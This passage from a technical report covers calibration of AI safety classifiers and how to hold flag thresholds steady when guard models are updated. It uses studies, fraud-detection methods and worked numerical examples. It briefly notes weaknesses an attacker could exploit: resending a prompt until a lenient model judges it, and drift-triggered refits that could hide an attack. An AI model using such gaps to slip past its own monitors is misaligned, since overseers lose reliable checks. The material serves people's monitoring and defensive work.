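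Temperature scaling worked much better in Hu's tests, where it cut the ECE of six general-purpose models by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Hu fitted each temperature on half of the benchmark items and tested it on the other half, so the fitting and test data were alike. The best temperature was also above 5 for five of the six models. Liu and colleagues searched only up to 5, although their guards may not have needed more.

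Temperature scaling can change many decisions at thresholds other than 0.5. Hu's best temperature for Gemma-2-9B was 6.2. After every logit is divided by 6.2, an item needs a raw score of 0.9998 to reach 0.80, so an operator who kept a threshold of 0.80 would flag far fewer items.

### More recent guards

Newer guards are not reliably better calibrated. Lek and colleagues averaged three measures over seven datasets. The log loss in the last column is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the guard gave to the correct label. Confident mistakes raise it the most, since −log(p) is 2.3 for an error at 90% confidence and 6.9 for one at 99.9%.

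| Guard | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.095 | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.127 | 0.127 | 1.69 |
| WildGuard | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 0.138 | 0.113 | 0.48 |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0.088 | 0.085 | 0.33 |

Llama Guard 4 did worse than its predecessor, Llama Guard 3, on all three measures. Its log loss was more than three times as high, so it must have given extremely high confidence scores to some wrong answers. Part of the difference may come from changes in Meta's policy between versions. Qwen3Guard ranked content best of all the guards but had one of the higher calibration errors.

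LLaDA-Guard is the researchers' own model, so an independent test would be more convincing. Most guards predict a verdict from the text. LLaDA-Guard hides parts of the text and measures how well it reconstructs them, first assuming the text is safe and then assuming it is unsafe. The score depends on the difference between the two results, so every hidden word contributes to it.

Published calibration errors for the same guard vary a lot. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, Liu and colleagues measured an ECE of 13.9% for Llama Guard 3, while Lek and colleagues measured 7%. Neither paper explains the gap, which could come from the bins, the prompt template or the software. The ranking of guards also differs between tests. Llama Guard 3 has a lower error than WildGuard in the table above, but a higher one in Hu's test (0.155 versus 0.092). WildGuard had trained on data that overlaps with one of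 Hu's benchmarks. An operator should compute both models' errors itself, with the same code.

A low ECE doesn't guarantee that a model catches most harmful items. In Hu's study, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE of the five models in the main ranking, 0.127, but missed 54% of harmful items. Half of Hu's items were harmful, and a model calibrated on that mix won't be calibrated on live traffic. On that mix, a calibrated score of 0.80 means the odds that an input is harmful are four to one. If harmful inputs fall to 1% of the total and nothing else changes, the odds become 4 to 99, so only about 4% of inputs with that score are harmful.

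Some recent guards give a graded risk score instead of a verdict. *FlexGuard* (2026) describes one that scores content from 0 to 100, with suggested thresholds of 20, 40 and 60 for strict, moderate and loose policies. These numbers come from a written scale of severity, so a score of 40 needn't mean a 40% chance of harm. An operator can instead pick the threshold with the highest F1 on a small labelled set, but F1 depends on how common harmful content is, so the set should resemble the operator's traffic.

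*ProbGuard* (2026) describes a guard designed to estimate the probability that a chatbot's reply will be unsafe before the chatbot finishes writing it. The researchers evaluate it by Brier score and a ten-bin ECE against targets they construct from language models' output distributions. Good calibration here means agreement with those targets, which an operator would still have to check against its own reviewers' labels.

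### Why the scores crowd near 0 and 1

Most guards are trained to output a one-word verdict for each example, with log loss on that word as the penalty. Raising the probability of the right verdict from 0.99 to 0.9999 still cuts the penalty from 0.01 to 0.0001, so training keeps pushing the two verdict logits apart long after the guard gets the example right. Only confident mistakes would counter this, and a large model makes few of them in training because it can fit nearly all of its labels. The labels also leave out disagreement among reviewers, so a prompt that split them three to two is still labeled "unsafe". Further training to please users may also worsen calibration. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, reports that it can do so in language models.

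Lek and colleagues argue that training on a single word also makes guards rely on a few telling fragments. They revealed prompts to several guards a tenth at a time, and the score often jumped from low to nearly certain when a phrase such as "credit card details" appeared. Liu and colleagues found something similar with one-word prompts. The original Llama Guard gave a blank prompt a 75.5% chance of being safe, but gave the one-word prompt "unsafe" only an 18.2% chance.

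Writing out the reasoning first probably makes a guard's scores more extreme, because the reasoning has usually determined the verdict before the guard gives it. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) reports that reasoning can raise accuracy while reducing recall at strict operating points. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* compares a reasoning guard with one that gives a score directly. The reasoning guard's scores were nearly all at 0 or 1, while the direct guard had an ECE of 4.3%, or 1.5% after temperature scaling.

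When many prompts have the same score, an operator has few usable thresholds. If 3% of benign prompts have a score of exactly 1, no threshold flags 1% of them. The operator has to flag at least 3% or nothing, and temperature scaling can't help because tied scores stay tied. Asking the model for a rating from 1 to 10 doesn't solve this, because it allows at most ten thresholds. In Hu's test, these ratings were better calibrated than the verdict probabilities for all six models, but they were worse at picking out the models' mistakes.

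Some ties come only from rounding. Logit differences of 7 and 12 correspond to scores of 0.9991 and 0.999994, which both become 1.00 at two decimal places. In bfloat16, a compact number format common in AI systems, the largest value below 1 is about 0.996, so both scores also round to 1. An operator that stores the difference between the two logits at higher precision can still tell the prompts apart and place a threshold between them.

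## What should be done about a shift?

An operator that finds a shift can change its threshold to suit the new classifier, or convert the new classifier's scores so the old threshold still works. Both have the same effect for an operator with one threshold. For example, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.84 flags the same prompts as keeping it at 0.80 and converting every score of 0.84 to 0.80. Conversion is more useful when a developer has many customers with their own thresholds, or when one score triggers several actions.

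The operator has to decide which property of the scores should stay the same. A Cisco method keeps constant the share of benign inputs that reach each score, while Feedzai keeps constant the share of all traffic that does. OpenAI says that its moderation scores represent the probability that content breaks a policy. Each property gives the people who set thresholds something to rely on, but a developer who improves a model can't in general preserve all three.

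### Re-setting the threshold on benign prompts

The simplest fix is to reset the threshold the same way as before. Shire and Kim scored 1,000 stored benign prompts with the updated model and set the threshold at the lowest score that no more than 1% of them reached. This required no new labels. In the nine cases of their first phase, the average false-positive rate after the reset was 0.98 to 1.02 times the target, or 0.96 to 1.02 times with fresh benign prompts instead of stored ones.

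These figures are averages over many random divisions of the prompts, so they show that the method is unbiased. A single re-set can still miss the target by a lot. An operator that wants to come closer needs more than 1,000 benign prompts, by the sample-size rule given earlier.

The re-set brings the false-positive rate back to 1%, but the true-positive rate at that setting can still differ from its value before the update. It ranged from 35% to 72% across the nine cases. After the Mistral update that had raised the false-positive rate to 15%, the re-set probe flagged 35% of harmful prompts, compared with 40% before the update. On a second dataset, the rate fell from 71% to 63% after the same update. In the other seven cases, the re-set probe flagged about as many harmful prompts as before, or more.

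The stored prompts have to resemble the benign traffic. *The base case*, the anonymous submission that also tracked probes across model updates, found that resetting the threshold restored the false-positive rate only when the benign inputs came from the population used to set the original threshold. The operator must also protect the stored prompts from tampering, because anyone who can change them can move the threshold.

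Shire and Kim tested two other repairs, which keep the threshold and adjust the probe's input. A probe normally standardises each number in the hidden state by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation, both measured on its training prompts. "Restandardisation" recalculates the mean and standard deviation using the updated model. With the original training prompts, half of them harmful, the false-positive rate was 1.01 to 1.71 times the target. With simulated live traffic, in which 1% of prompts were harmful, it was about 5 to 10 times the target on one dataset and more than 20 times on the other. In eight of the nine cases, restandardising on this traffic was worse than no repair, probably because the probe learned to treat the midpoint between harmful and benign prompts as its centre, and restandardising on traffic puts ordinary benign prompts there.

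The other repair, realignment, fits a transformation that makes the new model's hidden states resemble the old model's. In Duan's study, realignment repaired the ranking in all 111 cases that needed repair. In Shire and Kim's tests, it was much less successful at restoring the false-positive rate. One version left the rate off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases, and a more restricted version did so in 13 of 27. An operator that realigns a probe therefore still has to measure its false-positive rate, and may also have to re-set the threshold.

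### Cisco's fixed false-positive rate

Security teams often use one score for several decisions. For example, a team might block an input automatically at a threshold that flags 0.1% of benign inputs, and alert staff at one that flags 1%. Berlin describes a way to re-set every threshold at once by giving each converted score a fixed false-positive rate:

| Converted score | Share of benign inputs at or above it |
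|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10% |
| 0.30 | 1% |
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.01% |
| 0.85 | 0.001% |
| 0.95 | 0.0001% |

Between these anchors, the score changes in a straight line with the logarithm of the rate. From 10% down to 0.01%, every tenfold drop adds 0.20, so for a false-positive rate f,

converted score = 0.10 + 0.20 × log₁₀(0.1 / f)

In the running example, 1% of benign prompts score 0.80 or higher on the incumbent, so its raw score of 0.80 converts to 0.30. In world A, 1.15% of benign prompts score 0.80 or higher on the candidate, so its raw score of 0.80 converts to 0.288. An operator that keeps a threshold of 0.30 on the converted scores flags 1% of benign prompts with either model.

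To fit the conversion, the developer scores a set of benign inputs and sorts them from highest to lowest. Using the k-th highest of n scores as a threshold gives a false-positive rate of roughly k/n. This estimate is slightly too high for new inputs because the threshold came from the same sample, so Berlin uses (k − 0.3175)/(n + 0.365) instead. The correction hardly matters in practice, since with 50,000 benign inputs and a target of 0.1%, it changes the rate by about 0.6% of its value, while sampling error can change it by 28%. The developer then looks up the converted score for each rate and stores about 10,000 pairs of raw and converted scores in less than 200 kilobytes. At the next release, the developer repeats the procedure with the new model's scores and keeps the same anchors.

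Berlin tested the method on a public set of 284,807 card transactions, 492 of them fraudulent. He fitted the conversion to the scores of 59,706 legitimate transactions and measured the false-positive rate on 139,315 others:

| Converted score | Target rate | Raw score | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10% | 0.0008 | 10.053% |
| 0.30 | 1% | 0.0036 | 1.023% |
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 0.0207 | 0.1005% |
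| 0.70 | 0.01% | 0.9993 | 0.0093% |

This detector would be awkward to use without converting its raw scores, because the thresholds for 10%, 1% and 0.1% all lie below 0.03 and the one for 0.01% is almost 1.

The close match at 0.1% is partly luck. Only about 60 of the transactions used for fitting and 140 of those used for testing score above that threshold, so chance alone would typically produce an error of about 15%, but the measured error was 0.5%. The rate in the bottom row comes from only 13 transactions, and its 95% interval runs from 0.005% to 0.016%. According to the paper, 24 legitimate transactions share the highest score, which would make 0.04% the lowest possible rate above zero, yet the table lists 0.01%. For rates below what the benign set can measure, the method extends the curve in a straight line, so a converted score of 0.85 doesn't mean much without far more data. Berlin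 estimates that measuring 0.001% to within 50% would take about 1.5 million benign inputs.

Berlin fitted the conversion to a single version of a single fraud detector, although the paper's title refers to stable model updates. The appendices derive the sample-size rule and simulate the correction with random numbers, without using a retrained model. Shire and Kim's re-set uses the same principle and worked across real updates, so it provides the missing evidence at one threshold. Nobody seems to have published a test of the whole converted scale on successive releases of a safety classifier.

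### Feedzai's fixed share of traffic

Feedzai's clients choose thresholds partly to suit the number of cases that their fraud analysts can review, so the company tries to keep the number of alerts stable. Correia and colleagues use quantile mapping, which gives each new score the value that holds the same rank in a fixed reference distribution. Let q₁, q₂ and so on be scores at chosen ranks in the new model's distribution, and r₁, r₂ and so on the scores at the same ranks in the reference. For a raw score s between qᵢ and qᵢ₊₁,

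mapped score = rᵢ + (s − qᵢ) × (rᵢ₊₁ − rᵢ) / (qᵢ₊₁ − qᵢ)

Suppose the operator in the running example uses the incumbent's distribution as the reference. The incumbent's top 2% of prompts begins at a score of 0.77 and its top 1% at 0.91. The candidate's top 2% begins at 0.81 and its top 1% at 0.93. A prompt that the candidate scores at 0.87 is halfway between 0.81 and 0.93, so its mapped score is halfway between 0.77 and 0.91, which is 0.84. The operator keeps its threshold of 0.80, and the candidate flags about 1,790 prompts instead of 2,090.

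Using an existing system's distribution as the reference lets clients keep their thresholds when they move to a new system. Feedzai normally uses its own reference, which it keeps secret. The researchers suggest that for rare events such as fraud, most scores in the reference should be near 0, with a long tail towards 1, so that clients can choose more precisely among alert rates of 0.1% to 1%. The company fits a separate mapping for each client, because the same model produces different score distributions on different clients' traffic. Fitting the mapping needs no labels, and the mapping leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so it doesn't change the detection rate at a given false-positive rate.

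In production, Feedzai's errors became much smaller after it fitted a mapping to a client's own traffic. One new client spent 15 days on a default mapping, during which the system scored more than a million transactions. The default mapping produced about 18 times as many scores above 0.9 as intended. In the week after Feedzai switched to the fitted mapping, the number of scores was 1.5% below target in the 0.5 to 0.6 band, 11% off in the next band and 7.1% off in the one after that. The paper doesn't state the remaining error above 0.9, where the client's most important thresholds probably lie, but it reports larger errors in bands with few transactions.

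When Feedzai added a third model to another client's system, the old mapping would have produced too few alerts. A new mapping kept the scores close to the target distribution for the three months after the update, about as close as the old system's scores had been in the three months before. The share of fraud caught at a 1% false-positive rate was the same with either mapping, so the improvement in detection came entirely from the third model.

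### When harmful traffic increases

Correia and colleagues contrast their approach with those of Stripe Radar and Kount, two commercial fraud services whose scores represent the probability of fraud. When a wave of fraud begins, more transactions get high scores, and a client's analysts may receive more cases than they can handle. Sift provides a second score based on each event's rank in recent traffic, but Correia and colleagues say this second score makes the service harder to interpret. They describe their own fixed reference as a guarantee of stable operation.

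The guarantee depends on when Feedzai fits the mapping. Feedzai currently refits it when deploying an update, so between updates a wave of fraud would still raise the number of alerts. If Feedzai then refitted the mapping on traffic from the attack, the number would return to normal because the threshold had become more lenient. Feedzai plans to trigger refits automatically when the score distribution drifts, so an attack could trigger a refit that hides it unless Feedzai first checks why the distribution has drifted.

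In the running example, a refit could miss most of the harmful prompts. If prevalence rises from 1% to 5%, the number of harmful prompts rises from 1,000 to 5,000. An operator that keeps flagging 1,790 prompts can catch at most 36% of the harmful ones, even with a perfect classifier. The incumbent caught 80% before the rise.

Shire and Kim measured this effect with a method they call quantile transfer. It finds the old threshold's rank among the scores of 1,000 unlabelled traffic prompts and puts the new threshold at the same rank among the updated model's scores. When 1% of the traffic was harmful both before and after the update, the method worked well, with a false-positive rate of 0.98 to 1.09 times the target. The results were very different when the share of harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5%:

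| Harmful share after the update | True-positive rate, seven cases | True-positive rate, two cases on a second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.205 to 0.229 | 0.312 and 0.320 |
| 25% | 0.037 to 0.050 | 0.061 and 0.066 |

When 5% of traffic was harmful, the false-positive rate fell to between 0.12 and 0.31 times its target. Flagging a fixed share of traffic produced too few flags. In the seven cases in the first column, the original threshold flagged about 1.4% of traffic, which can catch at most 28% of the harm when 5% of traffic is harmful. The probe could still recognise harm, since re-setting the threshold on benign prompts gave true-positive rates of at least 0.35.

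An operator can detect this failure by measuring the new threshold's false-positive rate on stored benign prompts. A rate far below the target, as in these tests, suggests that harmful prompts are taking up more of the fixed share.

### OpenAI's fixed probability

OpenAI used to tell developers not to treat its moderation scores as probabilities, according to documentation quoted in a forum thread, *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*. It changed this with the model it released in September 2024, announcing that the scores now represented the probability of a policy violation more accurately. In a companion post on the developer forum, *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, OpenAI also told developers that with future models, "thresholds you set with a previous model should work very similarly."

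The move to the new scale shifted some scores considerably. A user replied to the post with one input's scores from the old and new models. The harassment score rose from 0.46 to 0.89, while the graphic violence score fell from 0.46 to 0.18. A developer with a threshold of 0.40 in both categories would have kept the first flag and lost the second. No single correction for all categories would fix scores that move in opposite directions, as these did, though one input can't show how scores moved in general.

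OpenAI's promise about future models seems to be untested. The company's information for developers from June 2026 still describes the September 2024 model, and its API reference, *Moderations*, lists no later dated version of that model and includes no calibration measurements. The forum post is also hard to reconcile with the developer guide's warning about recalibration, quoted earlier.

The argument for keeping probabilities fixed is that the best threshold then depends only on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let c_FP be the cost of flagging a benign input and c_FN the cost of missing a harmful one, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. If an input is harmful with probability p, flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP, and letting it through has an expected cost of p × c_FN. Flagging is cheaper once

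p × c_FN > (1 − p) × c_FP

The two costs are equal at

p = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

With calibrated scores, the threshold should be 0.20 if a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, and 0.01 if it is 99 times as bad. A threshold of 0.80 makes sense only if a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, which few safety teams would accept.

The standard reference for this rule is *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001). The rule is easy to get slightly wrong. An example in the documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, gives a threshold of 1/5 when a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm. The correct threshold is 1/6, because the rule uses the probability of harm, and 1/5 is the odds.

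The rule works for any calibrated model, so in principle an operator could replace one calibrated model with another without changing the threshold. But calibration can fail when the inputs change. *Lev-3B* (Betthauser, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained at Cisco to detect anomalies in computer logs. Its probabilities were close to calibrated on the logging systems it had seen in training. On a system held out of training, it confidently missed 2,105 anomalies and raised 84 confident false alarms. Temperature scaling removed almost all the confident false alarms but left most of the confident misses.

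Retraining on recent data doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *VX-One* (2026), a study of network-security triage, retraining made the model better at separating attacks from normal traffic but didn't improve its calibration. The test traffic included port scans, a kind of attack missing from the training data, and *VX-One* concluded that no estimate based on the model's existing probabilities could account for them without fresh labels. A developer therefore has to label new traffic repeatedly to keep a promise about probabilities, but needs no new labels for the promises about benign inputs and total traffic.

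A hosted service also has to calibrate its scores on one mix of traffic, although its customers' traffic may differ. As shown earlier, the same score means a much lower chance of harm where harmful content is rarer, so each customer would need its own correction before the cost rule gave the right threshold.

### Why a better model can't keep all three promises

When a new model catches more harmful inputs in the same traffic, the promises about benign inputs and total traffic conflict. Keeping the number of false alarms the same raises the total number of flagged inputs, and keeping that total the same requires fewer false alarms.

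To compare these with a fixed probability, suppose that the operator in the running example has calibrated the incumbent's scores, and that its old threshold of 0.80 now corresponds to a 20% chance of harm. It still flags the same 1,790 prompts. A different candidate, better than the one discussed so far, is also calibrated and divides the prompts as follows:

| Candidate's score | Prompts | Harmful | Benign |
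|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1,000 | 800 | 200 |
| 0.12 | 790 | 95 | 695 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 5 | 95 |
| 0.001 | 98,110 | 100 | 98,010 |

The operator can keep any one of the promises by choosing a suitable threshold. The last column gives the weighted total of errors, counting each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 4, the weighting for which 0.20 is the right threshold.

| What stays fixed | Threshold | Flags | Harmful caught | False alarms | Cost |
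|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent, for comparison | 0.20 | 1,790 | 800 | 990 | 1,790 |
| Probability | 0.20 | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Share of traffic | 0.12 | 1,790 | 895 | 895 | 1,315 |
| False-positive rate | 0.05 | 1,890 | 900 | 990 | 1,390 |

The candidate is better than the incumbent at all of these thresholds, but the threshold it needs depends on which quantity is held fixed. With a fixed probability, it raises fewer false alarms but catches no more harm than the incumbent. It catches more harm if the false-positive rate is fixed instead. The number of flags can also rise with a fixed probability, as it did earlier when a candidate gave different scores to prompts that the incumbent had scored alike.

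An operator can sometimes keep the false-positive rate, the share of traffic flagged and the probability at the threshold all unchanged. If the candidate ranks every prompt as the incumbent did, the operator can move the threshold to restore all the old decisions, which preserves the first two. The probability also stays the same if the operator calibrates both models. Conflicts arise when the candidate ranks prompts differently, and a better ranking is the reason to replace the incumbent.

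Flagging a fixed share of traffic can hide an improvement as well as a rise in harm. In the table, the number of flags stays at 1,790 while the candidate catches 95 more harmful prompts, so an operator who watches only that number would see no change. Because only 1,000 prompts are harmful, even a perfect classifier would have to flag 790 benign prompts to reach 1,790.

A fixed false-positive rate doesn't measure how many harmful prompts the classifier catches. If a classifier gave every prompt a random score, the operator could still set its threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, and it would then catch 1% of harmful ones. Berlin acknowledges this limit and recommends a separate comparison of how much each candidate detects at the same false-positive rate. His fraud detector caught 83% of fraud at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

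With a fixed probability threshold, the workload can jump when prevalence rises. If prevalence rose to 5% in the example above, the candidate would flag about 4,200 prompts instead of 1,000 at the same raw scores. If the operator then recalibrated the model for the new prevalence, the prompts that used to score 0.12 and 0.05 would also rise above 0.20, bringing the total to 5,450. The increase is justified in that the benefit of each extra flag outweighs its drawbacks. But this calculation leaves out the limit on how many cases reviewers can handle, which is why Feedzai fixes the share of traffic flagged.

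### Choosing what to keep fixed

The choice should depend on what happens after a flag. If the chatbot refuses every flagged prompt, each false positive means refusing an ordinary user's harmless prompt, so the natural fix is to reset the threshold using stored benign prompts. This fix also has the best evidence from real model updates. The operator then needs to score stored harmful prompts at the new threshold, because resetting it can reduce detection, as it did for the Mistral update.

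If flags go to a review team with a fixed capacity, keeping the share of traffic flagged stable prevents an update from overwhelming the reviewers. The operator should fit the mapping to a period it knows to be ordinary and avoid refitting it during an attack. To prevent a change in traffic from affecting the fit, the operator can score the same prompts with both models and match the candidate's flag rate to the incumbent's. Shire and Kim's quantile transfer failed because the traffic before and after the update had different amounts of harm.

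A fixed probability threshold suits an operator that can quantify the harm from each mistake and has enough recent labels to keep scores near the threshold calibrated. A developer that serves many customers could also provide more than one score, as Sift does. A customer that refuses flagged prompts automatically could use a score tied to the false-positive rate, while one with a review team could use a score tied to its share of traffic. Each customer would need to know which score it was using, because 0.80 would mean something different in each.

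## How do the comparisons feed a release decision?

A classifier release usually has four stages. The operator scores stored prompts with the new classifier, runs it in shadow mode, lets it decide a small share of live traffic, and then gives it all the traffic. Mistakes do little harm in the first two stages because the old classifier still makes every decision.

| Stage | What it can catch | What it can miss |
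|---|---|---|
| Stored prompts | Changed error rates on prompts with known labels | Kinds of prompt that aren't in the set |
| Shadow mode | A changed flag rate, changed decisions, slow responses | How users, attackers and reviewers react |
| Small share of live decisions | Complaints, review backlogs, new ways around the filter | Problems in small groups of users |
| Full release | Problems in small groups of users | Missed harm that nobody reports |

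Most public accounts of this process come from outside AI safety. Cloudflare, which filters web traffic, uses classifiers to detect bots. According to its *Evolving our machine learning to stop mobile bots*, engineers consider a new model ready for customer traffic when it beats the previous version on most of their test datasets, and they then run it in shadow mode. *Monitoring machine learning models for bot detection* describes the gradual release that follows, in which Cloudflare compares the two versions on narrow segments of traffic at each step. A safety team would need a stricter rule for the offline tests, because a new classifier could do better on most datasets and still miss more self-harm content than the old one.

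Shadow mode can also reveal practical faults. Correia and colleagues use it to check response times as well as score distributions, because Feedzai aims to return 99% of its scores within 30 milliseconds.

A small live stage is a poor way to measure the flag rate. Suppose the operator in the running example receives 100,000 prompts a day and lets the candidate decide 1% of them. The candidate would flag about 21 a day where the incumbent would have flagged 18, and the operator would need about two weeks to detect that difference reliably. In shadow mode, the operator could detect it in a day. The live stage is useful because it shows the consequences of the candidate's decisions, such as users complaining about refusals, reviewers falling behind, and the chatbot answering prompts that the incumbent would have blocked. The operator should assign whole accounts to the candidate. If it assigned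 individual prompts at random, an attacker could resend a prompt until the more lenient model judged it.

Some problems appear only after full release. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters that pass flagged requests to a less capable model. The company had said fewer than 5% of sessions would trigger the filters, but within hours users reported many false alarms, including an immunologist who had used standard cancer terminology, according to IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" also triggered the filters, though it got a normal answer within days. Neither article measures how often the filters fired, and Anthropic's estimate may have been right, since filters can fire in fewer than 5% of all sessions and still fire in most of a biologist's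 sessions.

### Anthropic's shadow test

Cunningham and colleagues give one of the few accounts of a shadow test at an AI laboratory. Their final system scored Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026. A probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic to a second classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. An operator needs a separate limit for each rate, because an update could double the number of escalations, and with it much of the computation, without changing how many users get a refusal.

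A public dataset can predict the live flag rate poorly. Anthropic set the thresholds of three earlier systems to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public dataset, though in one system this applied only to the second of two stages. In their first week on live traffic, the systems refused 0.073%, 0.038% and 0.036%. They didn't all protect the same Claude model, so differences in traffic may explain part of the spread.

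The improvement over Anthropic's original system is harder to judge. Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with a rate of 0.38% from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The 0.38% is the increase in refusals on 5,000 randomly sampled Claude.ai conversations. That is only about 19 conversations, so given sampling error, the true increase could be anywhere from 0.2% to 0.55%. The 0.05% is instead the share of a month's traffic that the new system flagged. The researchers don't report running both systems on the same traffic, which would have shown which decisions changed.

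Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, but defines it as a share of all queries and gives no labels for the flagged ones. Almost all traffic is presumably harmless, so the false-positive rate still can't be much above 0.05%. The test doesn't measure how many harmful queries the classifier misses.

Anthropic has since compared two classifiers on the same conversations. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes the newer system, in which Claude assesses each conversation after replying and flags some for investigation, but blocks nothing. On Claude Fable 5, this system caught 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier flagged and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a reported false-positive rate of 1%. The split by severity helps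 with a release decision because it shows that the missed conversations are mostly less urgent. But these percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't count harm that both miss.

### One decision worked through

Suppose the operator in the running example allows the flag rate to change by up to 10%. The candidate's 16.8% rise exceeds that limit. Reviewers then label 400 of the prompts on which the models disagree, which is enough to tell world A from world B.

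In world A, the 150 extra catches justify the 150 extra false alarms if a miss does more harm than a false alarm, but the reviewers may not have time to check 300 more flags. In world B, the candidate catches fewer harmful prompts and raises more false alarms. The operator can try raising the threshold until the candidate flags 990 benign prompts, the same number as the incumbent. The table uses assumed results for the raised thresholds.

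| Model | Threshold | Flags | Change in flags | Harmful caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 0.80 | 1,790 | | 800 | 990 |
| Candidate, world A | 0.80 | 2,090 | +16.8% | 950 | 1,140 |
| Candidate, world A | 0.82 | 1,920 | +7.3% | 930 | 990 |
| Candidate, world B | 0.80 | 2,090 | +16.8% | 700 | 1,390 |
| Candidate, world B | 0.85 | 1,630 | −8.9% | 640 | 990 |

In world A, a threshold of 0.82 keeps most of the improvement and brings the flag rate back inside the band. The operator should then test the candidate again on prompts that it didn't use to choose the threshold. The operator also needs some new labels, because at 0.82 the candidate no longer flags some prompts that both models flagged before, and reviewers haven't labelled those.

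No threshold makes the candidate as good as the incumbent in world B. At 0.85 it has the incumbent's false-positive rate but catches only 640 harmful prompts. Lowering the threshold below 0.80 to catch more would push false positives above 1,390. The operator shouldn't release this candidate as it is. The operator can send the developers examples of the harmful prompts that only the incumbent flags, but shouldn't reuse those examples in the next comparison.

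The bottom row also shows why a flag-rate check isn't enough. At a threshold of 0.85, the candidate flags 8.9% fewer prompts than the incumbent, which is within the 10% band. An operator who raised the threshold and repeated only that check would release a model that misses 360 harmful prompts instead of 200.

A partial release is sometimes possible. If the labels showed that all the losses were in one language, the operator could keep the old classifier for that language and use the new one for the rest. Feedzai already uses routing rules to choose a model by client or region.

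### How wide should the allowed band be?

Sift's band has separate lower and upper limits, which should be set on different grounds. If people review the flags, the upper limit depends on how many they can handle. With 100,000 prompts a day and time for 1,970 reviews, the limit is a 10% rise from 1,790 flags a day. At 2,090 flags a day, the queue would grow by 120 a day and reach 3,600 after a month. The 10% limit leaves no room for busy periods, so if a busy week brings 5% more flags than usual, the limit on the average rise should be about 5%.

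The lower limit depends on how many more harmful prompts the operator is willing to miss. Suppose it would accept 40 more misses a day. If the lost flags were as likely to be correct as the incumbent's other flags, a 5% fall in flags would lose 5% of the 800 harmful prompts the incumbent catches, or 40. The lower limit would then be −5%, and the candidate in the bottom row of the table would fail. In the worst case, every lost flag is on a harmful prompt, and a fall of only 2.2% would cause 40 more misses. A model can also catch fewer harmful prompts while flagging more prompts overall, as in world B at 0.80, so the operator needs a separate limit on the true-positive rate, measured on stored harmful prompts.

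If a flag leads to an automatic refusal, there is no review queue to protect, so the upper limit depends on how many wrong refusals the operator would accept to stop one more harmful request. Understanding AI attributes the strictness of Fable 5's filters to the underlying model's hacking ability. With such a model, one missed request could do far more damage than many wrong refusals, which would justify a high upper limit and very little tolerance for a fall.

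Limiting how far each release can differ from the previous one can still allow large changes over time. Five releases that each raise the flag rate by 10% raise it by 61% in total, and five that each lower it by 5% lower it by 23%. The operator should therefore also compare each candidate with a fixed baseline, such as the error rates it approved when it first set the threshold.

### Testing every threshold and slice

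Suppose the operator checks ten languages and five categories of harm, which makes 50 slices, and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the checks are independent, a candidate with no real problem has a 92% chance of triggering at least one alarm. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest remedy, divides the 5% by the number of checks, which leaves each slice a 0.1% chance of a false alarm. The confidence intervals then extend 3.29 standard errors to each side instead of 1.96, so the operator needs 2.8 times as many prompts for the same precision.

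This correction makes real losses in small slices harder to detect, which is a serious drawback for a safety classifier. The operator could instead run the checks without it and repeat any that raise an alarm on fresh prompts. On average, 2.5 of the 50 slices would raise a false alarm in the first run, but only about one release in eight would still have a false alarm after the repeat. Daily checks during the live stage add more tests, so the operator should count those too.

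Dadok mentions no correction for multiple testing across SafetyNet's 101 thresholds. Dividing the significance level by 101 would be too strict because the tests overlap so much. Testing only the thresholds in use removes most of the problem.

An operator can also reverse the burden of proof and approve a candidate only if every slice's interval lies inside the band. A candidate with one bad slice can then pass only if the test wrongly passes that slice, so adding slices doesn't make a wrong approval more likely, and the operator doesn't need to correct for multiple comparisons. But adding slices does make a wrong rejection more likely. If a good candidate has a 95% chance of passing each of 50 independent tests, it has only an 8% chance of passing them all. An operator using this rule needs large samples or a short list of the most important slices.

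### When customers own the thresholds

A developer that sells scores can't reset its customers' thresholds. When SafetyNet detects that an update would disrupt a customer, Sift either remaps the scores or contacts the customer before the launch. Its staff first look for the cause of the shift, such as a data field the customer recently added or a change in the amount of fraud. The customer then gets a table with a suggested replacement for each affected threshold. In the running example, the notice would suggest replacing 0.80 with about 0.84 to keep the number of flags the same. The customer has to make the change when the new model goes live, because if it did so even a day early, the incumbent would run at 0.84 and flag too little.

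Other developers give their customers less help. Cloudflare's *Updated attack score model* (2025) told customers to expect "some changes in observed attack scores" after an update meant to reduce false positives, but suggested no new thresholds. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide also warns of recalibration without suggesting new thresholds. Jigsaw planned to handle requests for higher Perspective API usage limits only until February 2026, so customers who want to score a large sample before the API shuts down may have to stay within their existing limits.

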